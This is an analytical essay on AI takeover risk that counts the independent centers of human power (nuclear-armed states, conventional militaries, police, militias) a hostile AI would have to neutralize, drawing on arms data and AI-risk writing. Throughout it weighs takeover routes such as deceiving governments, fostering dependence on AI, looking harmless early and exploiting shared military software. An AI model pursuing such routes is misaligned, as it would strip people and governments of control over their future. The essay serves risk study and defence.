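# How many independent centers of human power a hostile AI would have to neutralize

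## What counts as a center of human power, and how to count them

In discussions of AI risk, a takeover is an event in which one AI system, or many acting together, gains lasting control of the world against the will of the people in it. Human power is spread over governments, armed forces, companies, research institutions and communities in many places, although writers on the subject often treat humanity as a single opponent. To keep control, an AI would have to deal with every group that could stop it or later undo what it had done. How hard that would be depends partly on how many such groups exist and partly on whether the loss of one makes the loss of others more likely.

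### Disempowerment, extermination and the groups in the way

Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not most people survive. Extermination means killing all people, or so many that the species does not recover. RAND, the American research institute, chose an outcome of this kind for its study of extinction by AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment. Extinction in their strict sense requires the death of every living human, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, which could happen even if the population stays large and prosperous. They also describe an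 intermediate outcome, irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization.

The death toll is a poor measure of disempowerment. An event that killed 99% of 7.9 billion people would leave 79 million alive, and whether humanity was disempowered would depend on what organization, tools, knowledge, and land the survivors still had. An AI could also, in principle, disempower humanity without killing anyone.

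A center of power is a group, with its equipment and territory, that could resist an AI's control or rebuild the means to do so. A single armed person is too small to qualify, and a warehouse of weapons doesn't qualify without people to use them. Neutralizing a center means leaving it unable or unwilling to resist, by destroying it, capturing it, deceiving it, buying it off or making it dependent.

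The definition of a center should account for dependence on AI, because people can lose control without an obvious defeat. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, an overt takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. In the accumulative case, people hand over one function after another, each time for a sensible reason, and eventually the institutions that could have reversed this no longer work. Counting centers is still useful in that case, but the count must include only groups that could still run their affairs without the AI.

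A center of human power may be able to resist now, with existing forces and equipment, to rebuild later, or both. Rebuilding takes people, food, skills, written knowledge and enough time out of the AI's reach. A large industrial country can resist and rebuild, while a submarine crew can resist for some months but cannot rebuild. A remote farming region with schools and workshops would lose any battle fought this year, but it could perhaps rebuild over generations.

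The ability to rebuild matters because disempowerment is permanent by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one spares knowledge, coordination and the capacity for reconstruction. They add that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, so a claim of permanence needs separate evidence of why recovery would stay out of reach. An AI that won every battle but left one group able to rebuild would have won only temporarily. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that recovery may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe, so the two abilities can fail together.

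### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its main term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". This definition does not specify how many opponents there are. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contains a stricter version, which requires effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. Under the stricter version, the number of opponents matters directly, because each independent center can make its own moves and the AI needs an answer to all of them.

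The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes two useful qualifications. The advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

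In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blogger writing as pimpale proposes a test for decisive strategic advantage. An actor has it if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt every other actor's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The actor fails the test if even one rival keeps working somewhere, so rivals' ability to rebuild matters as much as their ability to fight.

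The same essay collects the main criticisms of the concept. Intelligence may convert into military strength slowly, because weapons need energy, materials and physical experiments. A victim may still be able to retaliate. Secrets leak, and rivals catch up. If AI improves over months or years rather than hours, several projects may advance side by side, none with a large lead. Each of these criticisms implies that more than one center would remain. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses historical analogies to respond to the objection about gradual progress, though he describes his case as at best one argument among many.

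The term has since entered debates about rivalry between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of a widely read 2024 essay on the race to advanced AI, for the view that the leader in that race would have a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. If he is right, nuclear-armed states add much less to the count than their arsenals suggest. But he is describing a state that uses AI against other states, and such a state starts with an army, a territory and a population, none of which a hostile AI would have at the outset.

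Sotala also defines a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths. Ten million is about 0.13% of 7.9 billion people. An AI could cause that many deaths without neutralizing a single center, so proof that it could do so would be very weak evidence that it could take control.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs might be able to defeat humanity through numbers alone. By defeat he means that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He assumes an AI that is no cleverer than a person, can do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer, and arrives around 2036. His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. Training takes about 10^30 operations, and running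 one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The hardware that trained the system could therefore supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. The copies would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and multiply.

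Karnofsky answers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, they will hold each other in check. He replies that this does not help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and coordinate with each other, because what then matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This treats each side as one block, which is a fair simplification for a contest of strength between two coordinated sides, where the number of human centers hardly matters. But lasting control also depends on whether some group outside the main contest would survive with the means to start again, and totals do not show that. The essay also assumes that the AIs coordinate. If they did not, some AI systems would be working for human centers, and the totals would look different.

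A third source of the question is *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023. The title contrasts Stuxnet, the computer worm that deceived technicians at an Iranian nuclear site, with Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films. The essay mainly argues that an AI has to beat governments, militaries and similar large organizations, and that individual people will offer almost no resistance once these have lost. It compares this outcome to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, where a few sizeable advantages were enough to upset a delicate political balance.

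If the claim holds, the AI faces perhaps hundreds of organizations rather than eight billion people, which makes the centers worth trying to count. But the essay offers little evidence for the second half of the claim. It also discusses resistance much more than rebuilding, even though survivors who reorganize are no longer just individuals. In the comments, one reader objected that the story depends on a single AI with no rival AI to stop it, and on humans having failed to keep control of dangerous equipment. Another called it exploratory engineering, meaning a sketch of what could happen under stated assumptions rather than a forecast.

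### Four tests of independence

Two centers are independent when losing one does not make losing the other more likely. Borders are a poor guide to independence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures may become correlated. Four questions help find these shared dependencies before they cause failures.

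One test of independence is whether each center has its own command. If two forces take orders from one headquarters, anything that removes or misleads it affects both. A force with its own command has leaders who can decide and act even when they hear nothing from outside.

One test of independence is whether each center has its own supplies. Armies need fuel, food, spare parts and ammunition, and towns need power and clean water. Two countries that buy the same critical part from one factory share a weakness, even if they are hostile to each other. Stockpiles delay shortages, so the test has to state a period. A center may be independent for three months but not for three years.

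One test of independence is whether each center has its own information and software. Centers that get their information from the same satellites, run the same operating systems or take advice from the same AI model can all be wrong at once. This test matters especially when the opponent is an AI. In the scenario of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, rival companies and states believe they are running separate AI systems, but one system controls them all. Those companies and states would still pass the other three tests.

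One test of independence is whether each center is in its own location, since a flood, a blackout or an attack can disable two centers in the same area. Distance also gives people time to learn what happened elsewhere. The loss of one center can therefore reduce the danger to another, because a warned government is harder to surprise.

Under these tests, one country can contain several centers. Suppose a large country has three parts. Its main army holds the interior, with its own fuel reserves and farmland. Its submarine fleet is at sea under captains who have standing authority to act if contact with the capital ends. A distant island province has its own power plants, food, garrison and elected government. If each part also runs its own communications and software, losing the capital would not bring down the fleet or the province, and the country counts as three centers.

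Five allied states might have separate parliaments but a single joint headquarters that commands their forces in wartime. They might also rely on one manufacturer to service all their aircraft, one satellite network to track positions, and one AI system to plan operations. Such an alliance would pass the test of location but fail the other three, so for the purpose of resisting an attack it would be close to one center.

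The count can depend on which ability is being assessed. The five allies have separate farmland, universities and workshops, so each might still be able to rebuild by itself if their joint forces collapsed. They therefore count as one center for resistance but up to five for recovery. The count can also depend on how an AI might neutralize them. The large country's three parts are hard to destroy together, but if all three would obey a lawful order from the national government to stand down, an AI could neutralize them all by deceiving that government. It is better to record independence as a matter of degree, against a stated kind of failure, than as a yes or no.

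### The effective number

Once the boundaries are drawn, the simplest count gives each center a value of one. This treats a superpower and a small island state alike. The effective number corrects for size. It is the number of equal-sized centers that would be as concentrated as the real, unequal ones, and the formula is

N = 1 / Σs²

where s is each center's share of the total and Σ means that one adds up the squares of all the shares.

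In an invented world with ten centers, one holds 50% of the total power, another holds 30%, and the remaining eight hold 2.5% each. The squares of these shares are 0.25 for the largest, 0.09 for the next, and 0.000625 for each small one, or 0.005 for the eight together. The sum is 0.345, and 1 divided by 0.345 is about 2.9. Power in this world is therefore about as concentrated as it would be among 2.9 equal centers.

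If power is measured in soldiers, Σs² is the chance that two independent random picks from all the world's soldiers come from the same center. Here that chance is 34.5%, compared with 10% if there were ten equal centers.

Ecologists use the formula to measure the diversity of species, and political scientists use it to count the parties in a parliament. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book on such measures, treats the plain count and the effective number as cases of one general formula, (Σs^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which the order q sets how much weight the large members get. Order 0 gives the plain count, which is 10 in the invented world. Order 1, taken as a limit, gives 4.2. Order 2 gives the effective number, 2.9. As the order grows without limit, the result approaches 2, which is one divided by the largest share. The book uses the great apes as an example. There are eight species,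 but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so the effective number of species is barely above one.

*Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains that the plain count is never below the effective number, and that the two are equal only when all shares are equal. In its example, a species with one individual out of nine adds 1 to the plain count but only about 0.01 to the sum of squares. Variations on the invented world show the same thing for centers of power, and how much the counts depend on the tests of independence.

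| Invented case | Plain count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten centers with 10% each | 10 | 10.0 |
| One with 50%, one with 30%, eight with 2.5% | 10 | 2.9 |
| The same two large centers, and eighty with 0.25% | 82 | 2.9 |
| The 50% center proves to be two independent halves | 11 | 4.5 |
| The 50% and 30% centers prove to be one | 9 | 1.6 |

Splitting the eight small centers into eighty adds 72 to the plain count but barely changes the effective number. The effective number falls from 2.9 to 1.6 if the two largest centers turn out not to be independent of each other. Most of the effort in estimating it reliably should therefore go into examining the ties between the largest centers.

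### When each count applies

If one surviving center is enough to undo the AI's control, the AI has to neutralize all ten, and a center with 2.5% of the power is as much of an obstacle as one with 50%. The plain count is then the right one, provided that every center in it could undo the AI's control alone. The count should exclude communities too small to keep up their skills or feed their specialists, so it needs a minimum community size, which is usually uncertain.

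Now suppose that only the large centers can win, because the outcome depends on forces that exist today and the contest ends within weeks. The eight small centers then change little, and 2.9 describes the situation better than 10. But that figure does not mean that the AI must neutralize three centers, because the loss of the two largest removes 80% of the total and leaves no center with more than 2.5%.

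The effective number is usually the better measure of the ability to resist now, while the plain count is usually better for the ability to rebuild. A small state with a few weapons that can do unacceptable damage is an exception, because it has far more influence than its share of soldiers or money suggests. Its shares would have to be measured some other way or set aside.

People disagree about how much a single survivor should count. In the comments on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one reader argued that once humans are down to small bands, the AI keeps going and is unlikely to leave them in peace for long. Another compared the remaining resisters to deer that have decided to fight humanity. If they are right, a small center can rebuild only as long as the AI neglects it. A plain count of centers would then be less informative but still useful, because an AI that has to suppress every survivor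 indefinitely must do so everywhere survivors live, and more places mean more chances to miss something. How much a survivor should count depends on whether a small group would have enough time and privacy to rebuild.

The effective number also depends on whether the shares measure soldiers, warheads, computing power, trained engineers or farmland. A country with half of the world's warheads may make few advanced chips and grow little of the food that survivors would need. An effective number for human power as a whole would require weights for all of these, and there is no agreed set. Counting separately for each job that a center might have to do is more informative.

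## Nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and even the smallest of their arsenals could kill millions of people. No other human organizations can do so much damage so quickly, so these states are a natural place to start counting the centers that could resist an AI. But their weapons are meant to deter other governments, and it is unclear how much they would help against software.

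### The nine arsenals

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Some 4,012 warheads were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while the rest of the stockpile was in central storage and would need preparation before use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all American or Russian, with smaller numbers in France and Britain.

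| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Armed submarines at sea | Who may order a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Yes | The president |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Yes | The president alone |
| China | 620 | 34 | Near-continuous patrols, possibly armed | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping |
| France | 290 | 280 | Yes | The president |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | One at all times | The prime minister |
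| India | 190 | 12 | Occasional patrols by one boat, possibly armed | A political council chaired by the prime minister |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | No | A command authority chaired by the prime minister |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Probably not in peacetime | Not published, presumably the prime minister |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | No | Kim Jong Un |

All the warhead figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The following month, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, about 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in a count for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same world totals as SIPRI but only 3,912 deployed warheads, which was SIPRI's figure a year earlier.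 SIPRI raised its figure mainly because it reassessed Russian deployments and judged that China and India had put more warheads on operational forces. India's entry in the submarine column depends on that judgment, which is very uncertain.

Governments reveal less about who may order a launch. The American president can order one without anyone's agreement. Russian doctrine reserves the decision for the president, but the defense minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own command terminals, and outsiders do not know whether either must concur. In Pakistan, a civilian chairs the National Command Authority, but the army has great influence over it. Generally, one person or a small committee controls each arsenal. Under the test of separate command, an arsenal of 3,700 warheads counts as one center if one person decides whether to launch them.

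### Nine states, or fewer than three

Russia holds 45.2% of the stockpiled warheads and the United States 38.0%. The squares of those shares add up to 0.348, and the other seven states add only 0.006. Dividing one by the total gives an effective number of 2.8 states, though this depends somewhat on what one counts.

| What is counted | States that have any | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled warheads | 9 | 2.8 |
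| All warheads, including retired ones | 9 | 2.7 |
| Deployed warheads | 6 | 2.5 |
| Nuclear-powered submarines with ballistic missiles | 6 | 4.4 |

The submarine figure comes from fleets of 14 American, 13 Russian, six Chinese, four British, four French and three Indian boats. Submarines are spread more evenly than warheads because a state needs several boats to keep one on patrol. Uncertainty in the estimates has little effect on these results. With 4,600 Russian warheads, the effective number for stockpiles is still 2.8. If China doubled its stockpile and the others stayed the same, the effective number would rise to 3.1.

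The effective number of 2.8 is misleading for deterrence, because even North Korea, with 0.6% of the warheads, can restrain much larger states by threatening their cities. Nine is the better count, though several of the nine governments can threaten cities only in their own region. The effective number matters more for a task that uses up many warheads.

Britain is only partly independent. It decides alone whether to fire, but it has bought the right to 58 missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and its warhead is a modified American design. Kristensen and Korda report that the second Trump administration's unpredictability raised significant doubts in 2025 about the reliability of this partnership. Britain passes the test of separate supplies over the few months that matter in a war, but it might not over a decade or two. Counting Britain and the United States as one for that reason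 would give eight states, with an effective number of 2.7.

In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and they set up a joint steering group whose work may include aligning submarine patrols. Each still gives its own orders, and counting them as one center would leave the effective number at 2.8. The roughly 100 to 120 American bombs at bases in Europe add no centers, because the United States keeps custody of them.

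The most important tie is between Russia and the United States. If they count as one, the effective number falls to 1.4. They would not be independent in any disaster that one took for an attack by the other, because each has built its forces to destroy an attacker in return. This is true even though they are rivals with separate commands, suppliers and territories. India and Pakistan have the same problem on a smaller scale.

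### Forces meant to outlast a capital

If killing a state's leaders made its nuclear weapons useless, the state would be a tempting target. Nuclear planners therefore want three things to survive a first strike: some of the weapons, somebody with the authority to use them, and a way to get the order to the crews. Keeping submarines at sea protects some of the weapons. Britain and the Soviet Union found very different ways to preserve the authority and transmit the order.

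Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks each letter in a safe on board. A captain may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and their designated stand-in. The contents are secret, and the navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The choices usually mentioned are to retaliate, to hold fire, to leave the decision to the captain, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. Because the order is already on board, no one has to send it from London after an attack.

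The Soviet Union brought its Perimeter system into service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether the links to the general staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, launch authority would pass to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting the firing order to the surviving missiles. In most accounts the crew makes the final decision, although Western writers, who nicknamed the system "Dead Hand", often describe it as fully automatic. Russian commanders have since said it still exists.

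A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system.

These arrangements are more accurately treated as protection for existing centers of power than as new ones, so the count stays at nine, though each of the nine becomes harder to remove by force. A British submarine is part of the same center as the government in London for as long as that government exists. If London were destroyed, the submarine would still have a commander, about 40 warheads and supplies for a while. Kristensen and Korda cite reports that British patrols have lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years. The submarine could therefore act as a separate center for perhaps half a year, with one major decision to make, whether to fire. It could not hold territory, replace a missile or keep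 up a campaign. Perimeter's bunker crew would be in much the same position.

Both arrangements take effect only after violent, visible destruction, so they do not protect against an AI that neutralizes a government by deceiving it or making it dependent. If an AI did this in Britain, London would still be standing and the radio would still be on the air, so no captain would have grounds to open a letter. If it did the same in Russia, Perimeter would detect no explosions.

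They also assume that the attacker is another state. If an AI caused a catastrophe violent enough for a captain to open the letter, and the letter ordered retaliation, the captain would have little chance of learning who was responsible. The missiles would most likely hit a foreign country that had done nothing, which would remove a center of human power without affecting the AI.

### The electromagnetic-pulse option

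Nuclear weapons might still be useful against the machines that an AI runs on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines a last resort in which the United States would detonate warheads in space. A detonation there sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where its fast first component induces high voltages in wires and can burn out small electronic parts. Vermeer chose to study this option because one country could carry it out alone, quickly and with effects around the world. He assumes a rogue AI that has spread or is about to spread across the globe, poses an imminent threat to human well-being and the US government, and might be able to survive without human maintainers.

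An attack would take many warheads because each one produces a strong field over only a limited area. A single pulse can reach more than a million square kilometers, but its field exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take some 50 to 100 detonations. As an extreme illustration, Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take 150. The same arithmetic gives 1,500 for all of the land. He read the coverage area off a figure in a 2010 technical study, so these numbers are rough.

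The size of an arsenal does matter for this task. Only Russia, the United States and France have at least 150 deployed warheads, and only Russia and the United States have at least 1,500. That leaves two or three of the nine nuclear-armed states, which is close to the effective number. Their warheads and missiles would also have to suit the task, and Vermeer lists this among the necessary assumptions.

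Even with enough warheads, the pulse might not disable the AI. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field inside it to a tenth, and masonry and concrete also weaken it significantly. The materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Many modern devices also have some protection against static discharge, which helps against a pulse. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know the actual effect without setting off a pulse. The power grid is more vulnerable than the computers, so the attack might work by cutting off their electricity. But people depend on the same grid, so if the AI had backups or shielded robots, the attack could leave humanity worse placed to fight. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the upper atmosphere recover, and how long that would take is unknown.

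Without prior talks and some credible signal of intent, an American attack of this kind would look to other nuclear-armed states like the start of a nuclear war, and Vermeer expects it could draw a nuclear response from adversaries and even partners. He doubts that all of his conditions could be met, particularly for a global attack. If the authorities knew which facilities mattered, he writes, they would probably do better to cut power to those data centers or their region.

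Having nine separate nuclear arsenals makes it more likely that at least one would survive, but it also makes it harder to use one against an AI without provoking retaliation. The other eight governments would have to understand what was happening and agree to hold fire, perhaps within hours. Planning ahead would help, and Vermeer recommends it, but the more independent the nine states are, the harder it becomes to get that agreement in time.

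### Could AI expose hidden forces?

Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that the leader in AI would have a decisive advantage even over nuclear deterrents. The mechanism usually proposed is better detection of submarines and mobile launchers, which survive because an enemy cannot find them. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones already collect more data than analysts can examine. An advanced AI might combine those data, find patterns that people miss and design better sensors. If it could track every submarine and launcher at once, its owner could destroy them in one strike, and missile defenses might stop whatever was left. The victim would be unable to retaliate, which would end the nuclear balance, since that balance depends on each side being able to do so. Even if no AI could do this, a state that expected to lose its deterrent might feel pressure to act while it still had one.

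This argument depends almost entirely on finding all of the forces at the same time. The United States has about 970 warheads on its submarines, or roughly 80 for each of the 12 boats that normally carry missiles. An attacker that lost track of a single boat on patrol could lose dozens of cities, so it would need near-perfect tracking in several oceans at once. Because the strike could never be rehearsed, a leader would have to risk the country on a system that had worked only in simulations.

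Physics also limits what better analysis can do. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so finding a submarine from far away depends mainly on sound. Modern submarines are very quiet, and no software can recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Detecting them would require building and placing many new sensors, which takes years and is hard to hide.

The states being tracked would also respond with AI of their own. According to Kristensen and Korda, perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states modernize their arsenals is to keep a secure second strike as rivals' weapons and defenses improve. China's new silo fields are an example of a cheap response. SIPRI estimates that China has 320 silo launchers for one type of missile but only about 150 warheads for them. An attacker who could see every silo would still not know which ones were loaded and would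 have to aim at all of them.

Other evidence favors the pessimists, since conventional weapons have already damaged nuclear forces. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and the fleet fell from around 67 to about 60. In May of that year, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. These attacks did not come close to disarming either state or involve submarines at sea, but they show that a determined opponent can reach some delivery systems without using a nuclear weapon.

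New submarines also take many years to build. Britain began building its next class in 2016 and expects the first boat in the early 2030s. The first American Columbia-class submarine will not go on patrol before 2031. If AI improved detection within two or three years, the fleets exposed to it would mostly be today's. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast detection will improve. States that hide their forces will have time to adapt if progress is slow, but might not if it is fast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to work on resilience and on countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons however the technology develops. That advice is sensible if nobody can predict the pace of progress.

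On present evidence, a complete disarming strike against Russia or the United States looks unlikely for some years, but the smaller forces are more vulnerable. Britain always has one missile submarine at sea, and India sends one out occasionally. If better detection allowed an attacker to eliminate every arsenal except the two largest, the number of nuclear-armed states would fall from nine to two. The effective number would fall only from 2.8 to 2.0, so tracking it alone would miss most of the change.

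### An opponent with no cities

The dispute over detection is about states, which have populations to lose. Deterrence works by threatening something the opponent wants to keep, and it is not clear what that would be for a hostile AI. It would need computers, electricity and a supply of chips, but these are in populated countries, and a government that destroyed them would be destroying its own or its neighbors' property. If copies of the AI ran in many places, losing one site might matter little to it. Vermeer leaves deterrence, coercion and persuasion out of his paper, though he thinks such methods would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

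The threat of nuclear war would deter a hostile AI more while it still relied on people to run power stations and replace broken parts, because a war would ruin that support. The deterrent would weaken as the AI acquired robots and factories that it could run alone. The arsenals may therefore protect humanity best early on, when an AI would also be most careful to look harmless.

An AI would also have less need than a rival state to find the submarines. To neutralize a nuclear-armed state, it would only have to ensure that the few people who can order a launch never see a reason to do so, or never see a target worth firing at. A government with 3,700 warheads could be neutralized without losing any of them if it did not know it had an enemy. Secrecy is high, but Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, and they report the common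 assumption that it mainly does support work such as maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring. If AI moved into warning and crisis advice, leaders would depend on it to understand events, and the nine nuclear-armed states would become less independent of one another the more they used similar tools.

Having nine separate nuclear-armed states would offer the least protection if a hostile AI gained control of one of their governments. The AI could then threaten the cities of the other eight, while they could threaten only a population that the AI might not care about. Deterrence would restrain the eight human governments but perhaps not the AI, which would have needed to win over only one of the nine centers.

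## Other militaries, police forces and armed populations

Most governments have no nuclear weapons, but nearly all have soldiers, who can guard a power station, search a building or hold a province for years. Nuclear weapons can do none of this, so ordinary forces might be more useful against an opponent with no cities to threaten. Ordinary forces are also far more numerous than nuclear arsenals, although many buy their aircraft, ammunition and software from the same few countries.

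### Some 170 militaries

The International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly survey, *The Military Balance* (2026), covers the armed forces of over 170 countries. Around twenty other states have no military, depending on how one is defined. Gilsinan (2014), *These 22 Countries Don't Have a Military*, took its figure from the CIA's *World Factbook* and noted that the count rises to 23 if the Vatican's Swiss Guard is not considered a military. WFAE (2014), an American public radio station, listed six of these states that have paramilitary security forces, including Iceland, Panama and Haiti. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 but has a paramilitary force of about 8,400, according to Army Technology's *Costa Rica*. Most of the others are very small countries whose armies would add little if they had them.

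Military spending is much more concentrated than the number of militaries suggests. SIPRI (2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025. The United States accounted for 33%, China for 12%, Russia for 6.6%, Germany for 3.9% and India for 3.2%. The 40 largest of about 170 spenders accounted for 94%. The effective number of spenders is 7.4, compared with 2.8 for stockpiled nuclear warheads.

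Military spending became more evenly distributed among countries in 2025. American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because the United States gave less financial aid to other countries' forces, while the rest of the world spent 9.2% more. If the American share had stayed at its 2024 level, the effective number would have been about 6.

Budgets are an imperfect measure of strength. China spends about a third as much on its military as the United States but, according to Forces News, has the world's largest navy by number of ships. SIPRI's total also leaves out several states, including North Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and its figure for China is an estimate. These gaps have little effect on the result. If China spent $250 billion rather than $336 billion, the effective number would still be 7.3.

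### Forces that share a supplier

Independence also requires separate supplies, and few militaries make all of their own weapons. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) lists 162 states that imported major arms between 2021 and 2025 but only 66 that supplied them. The United States provided 42% of exports, more than the next seven suppliers together, and was among the top three suppliers for 76 states. The effective number of suppliers, measured by exports, is 4.9.

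George and colleagues also list the main suppliers of the 40 largest arms importers. Thirteen of the 40 biggest military spenders bought at least half their imported arms from the United States, including Japan (95%), South Korea and Italy (93% each), Britain (85%) and Saudi Arabia (77%). If those thirteen and the United States count as one center, it has 51% of world military spending, and the effective number falls from 7.4 to 3.5. Other ways of grouping give similar or lower results.

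| Forces counted as one center | Share of world spending | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None (the largest is the United States) | 33% | 7.4 |
| The United States and 13 states that buy at least half of their imported arms from it | 51% | 3.5 |
| All 32 members of NATO | 55% | 3.1 |
| The United States and 17 states for which it is the largest foreign supplier | 57% | 2.9 |
| NATO and seven other states that buy at least half of their imported arms from the United States | 65% | 2.2 |

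Grouping India and Algeria with Russia, and Pakistan with China, has little further effect. It would lower the 2.9 in the table to 2.8.

These groupings all exaggerate dependence, because they are based only on what a country imports and leave out what it makes at home. South Korea buys almost all of its imported arms from the United States, but it is also the world's ninth-largest arms exporter and has foreign orders for 820 tanks. Applying the rule to every country would put Germany in a group led by Israel, which provided 55% of German arms imports, and China in one led by Russia, although China's arms imports have fallen by 72% in five years and are now small.

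Dependence also varies by type of weapon. At the end of 2025 the ten largest suppliers had foreign orders for about 1,450 combat aircraft, 936 of them American, which gives an effective number of 2.3 suppliers. The figure is 4.5 for tanks and similar vehicles and 5.4 for ground-based air defense systems. A country would therefore find it easier to reduce its reliance on the United States for ground weapons than for combat aircraft. Twelve European states are instead increasing their reliance, with a combined 466 American F-35 aircraft on order or selected for future orders.

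A force that lost its supplier could still fight with the aircraft and ammunition it already had. The figure of 7.4 is therefore the better guide to the first weeks of a conflict, and the lower figures matter more in a war that lasts years. States can sometimes find new suppliers in that time. At least 36 countries have sent major weapons to Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States provided 41% of Ukraine's arms imports over the five years. When American deliveries fell in 2025, European states filled the gap, according to the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press. Russia has also found new routes for components that sanctions cut off, though SIPRI reports that some of the new suppliers charge more.

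Both countries could switch suppliers because dozens of other industrial states were still producing and willing to sell. A military fighting an AI that controlled most of the world's industry would have far fewer sellers, so how long it lasted would depend on its own factories, repair shops and stockpiles.

Shared software could make separate forces fail much faster than a shortage of parts would. A country that lost its supplier of spare parts would have months or years to find another, but commanders who took advice from the same model could all be wrong on the same day. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies and expect the companies' models to become part of existing military tools. The US Department of Defense is also developing a command network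 in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders, and an extended version includes key allies. The NATO row in the table is a pessimistic guide to the effect of such a network, because each member still has its own government and can refuse to act.

### Police, reserves, militias and armed civilians

Besides national armies, there are police forces, reserves, militias and armed civilians. Many of these are not separate centers of power, so a count that included them all, which might reach the thousands, would be too high.

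The police normally belong to the same center as the government they obey. An AI that controlled the government could order them to stand down or to arrest anyone who objected. If the government collapsed, it would make more sense to count locally run police separately, because they would still have leaders, light weapons and detailed knowledge of their district. They could keep order, guard food stores and waterworks, and notice strangers or unexplained activity, but they could not stop an army, replace their vehicles or act against a data center in another country. Most also rely on commercial phone networks and shared databases, so they might lose contact with one another when they most needed it.

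Reserves strengthen existing centers of power without adding new ones. Reservists generally draw weapons from the same depots as the regular army and answer to the same headquarters. They could replace losses and guard more places, but they would run short of ammunition when the regulars did. They might matter more after a defeat, because they live all over the country and many have civilian trades that survivors would need.

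Militias and insurgents meet the criterion of separate command, and some have survived years of fighting against a state. SIPRI reports that Somalia has raised its military spending by 173% since 2016, yet the Islamist group al-Shabab has gradually gained territory. George and colleagues found four armed groups outside government control that received major weapons in 2021–25. One of them, the Houthi movement in Yemen, received 9% of Iran's arms exports. Another, the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, obtained artillery and air defenses from unknown suppliers during its war with the national army.

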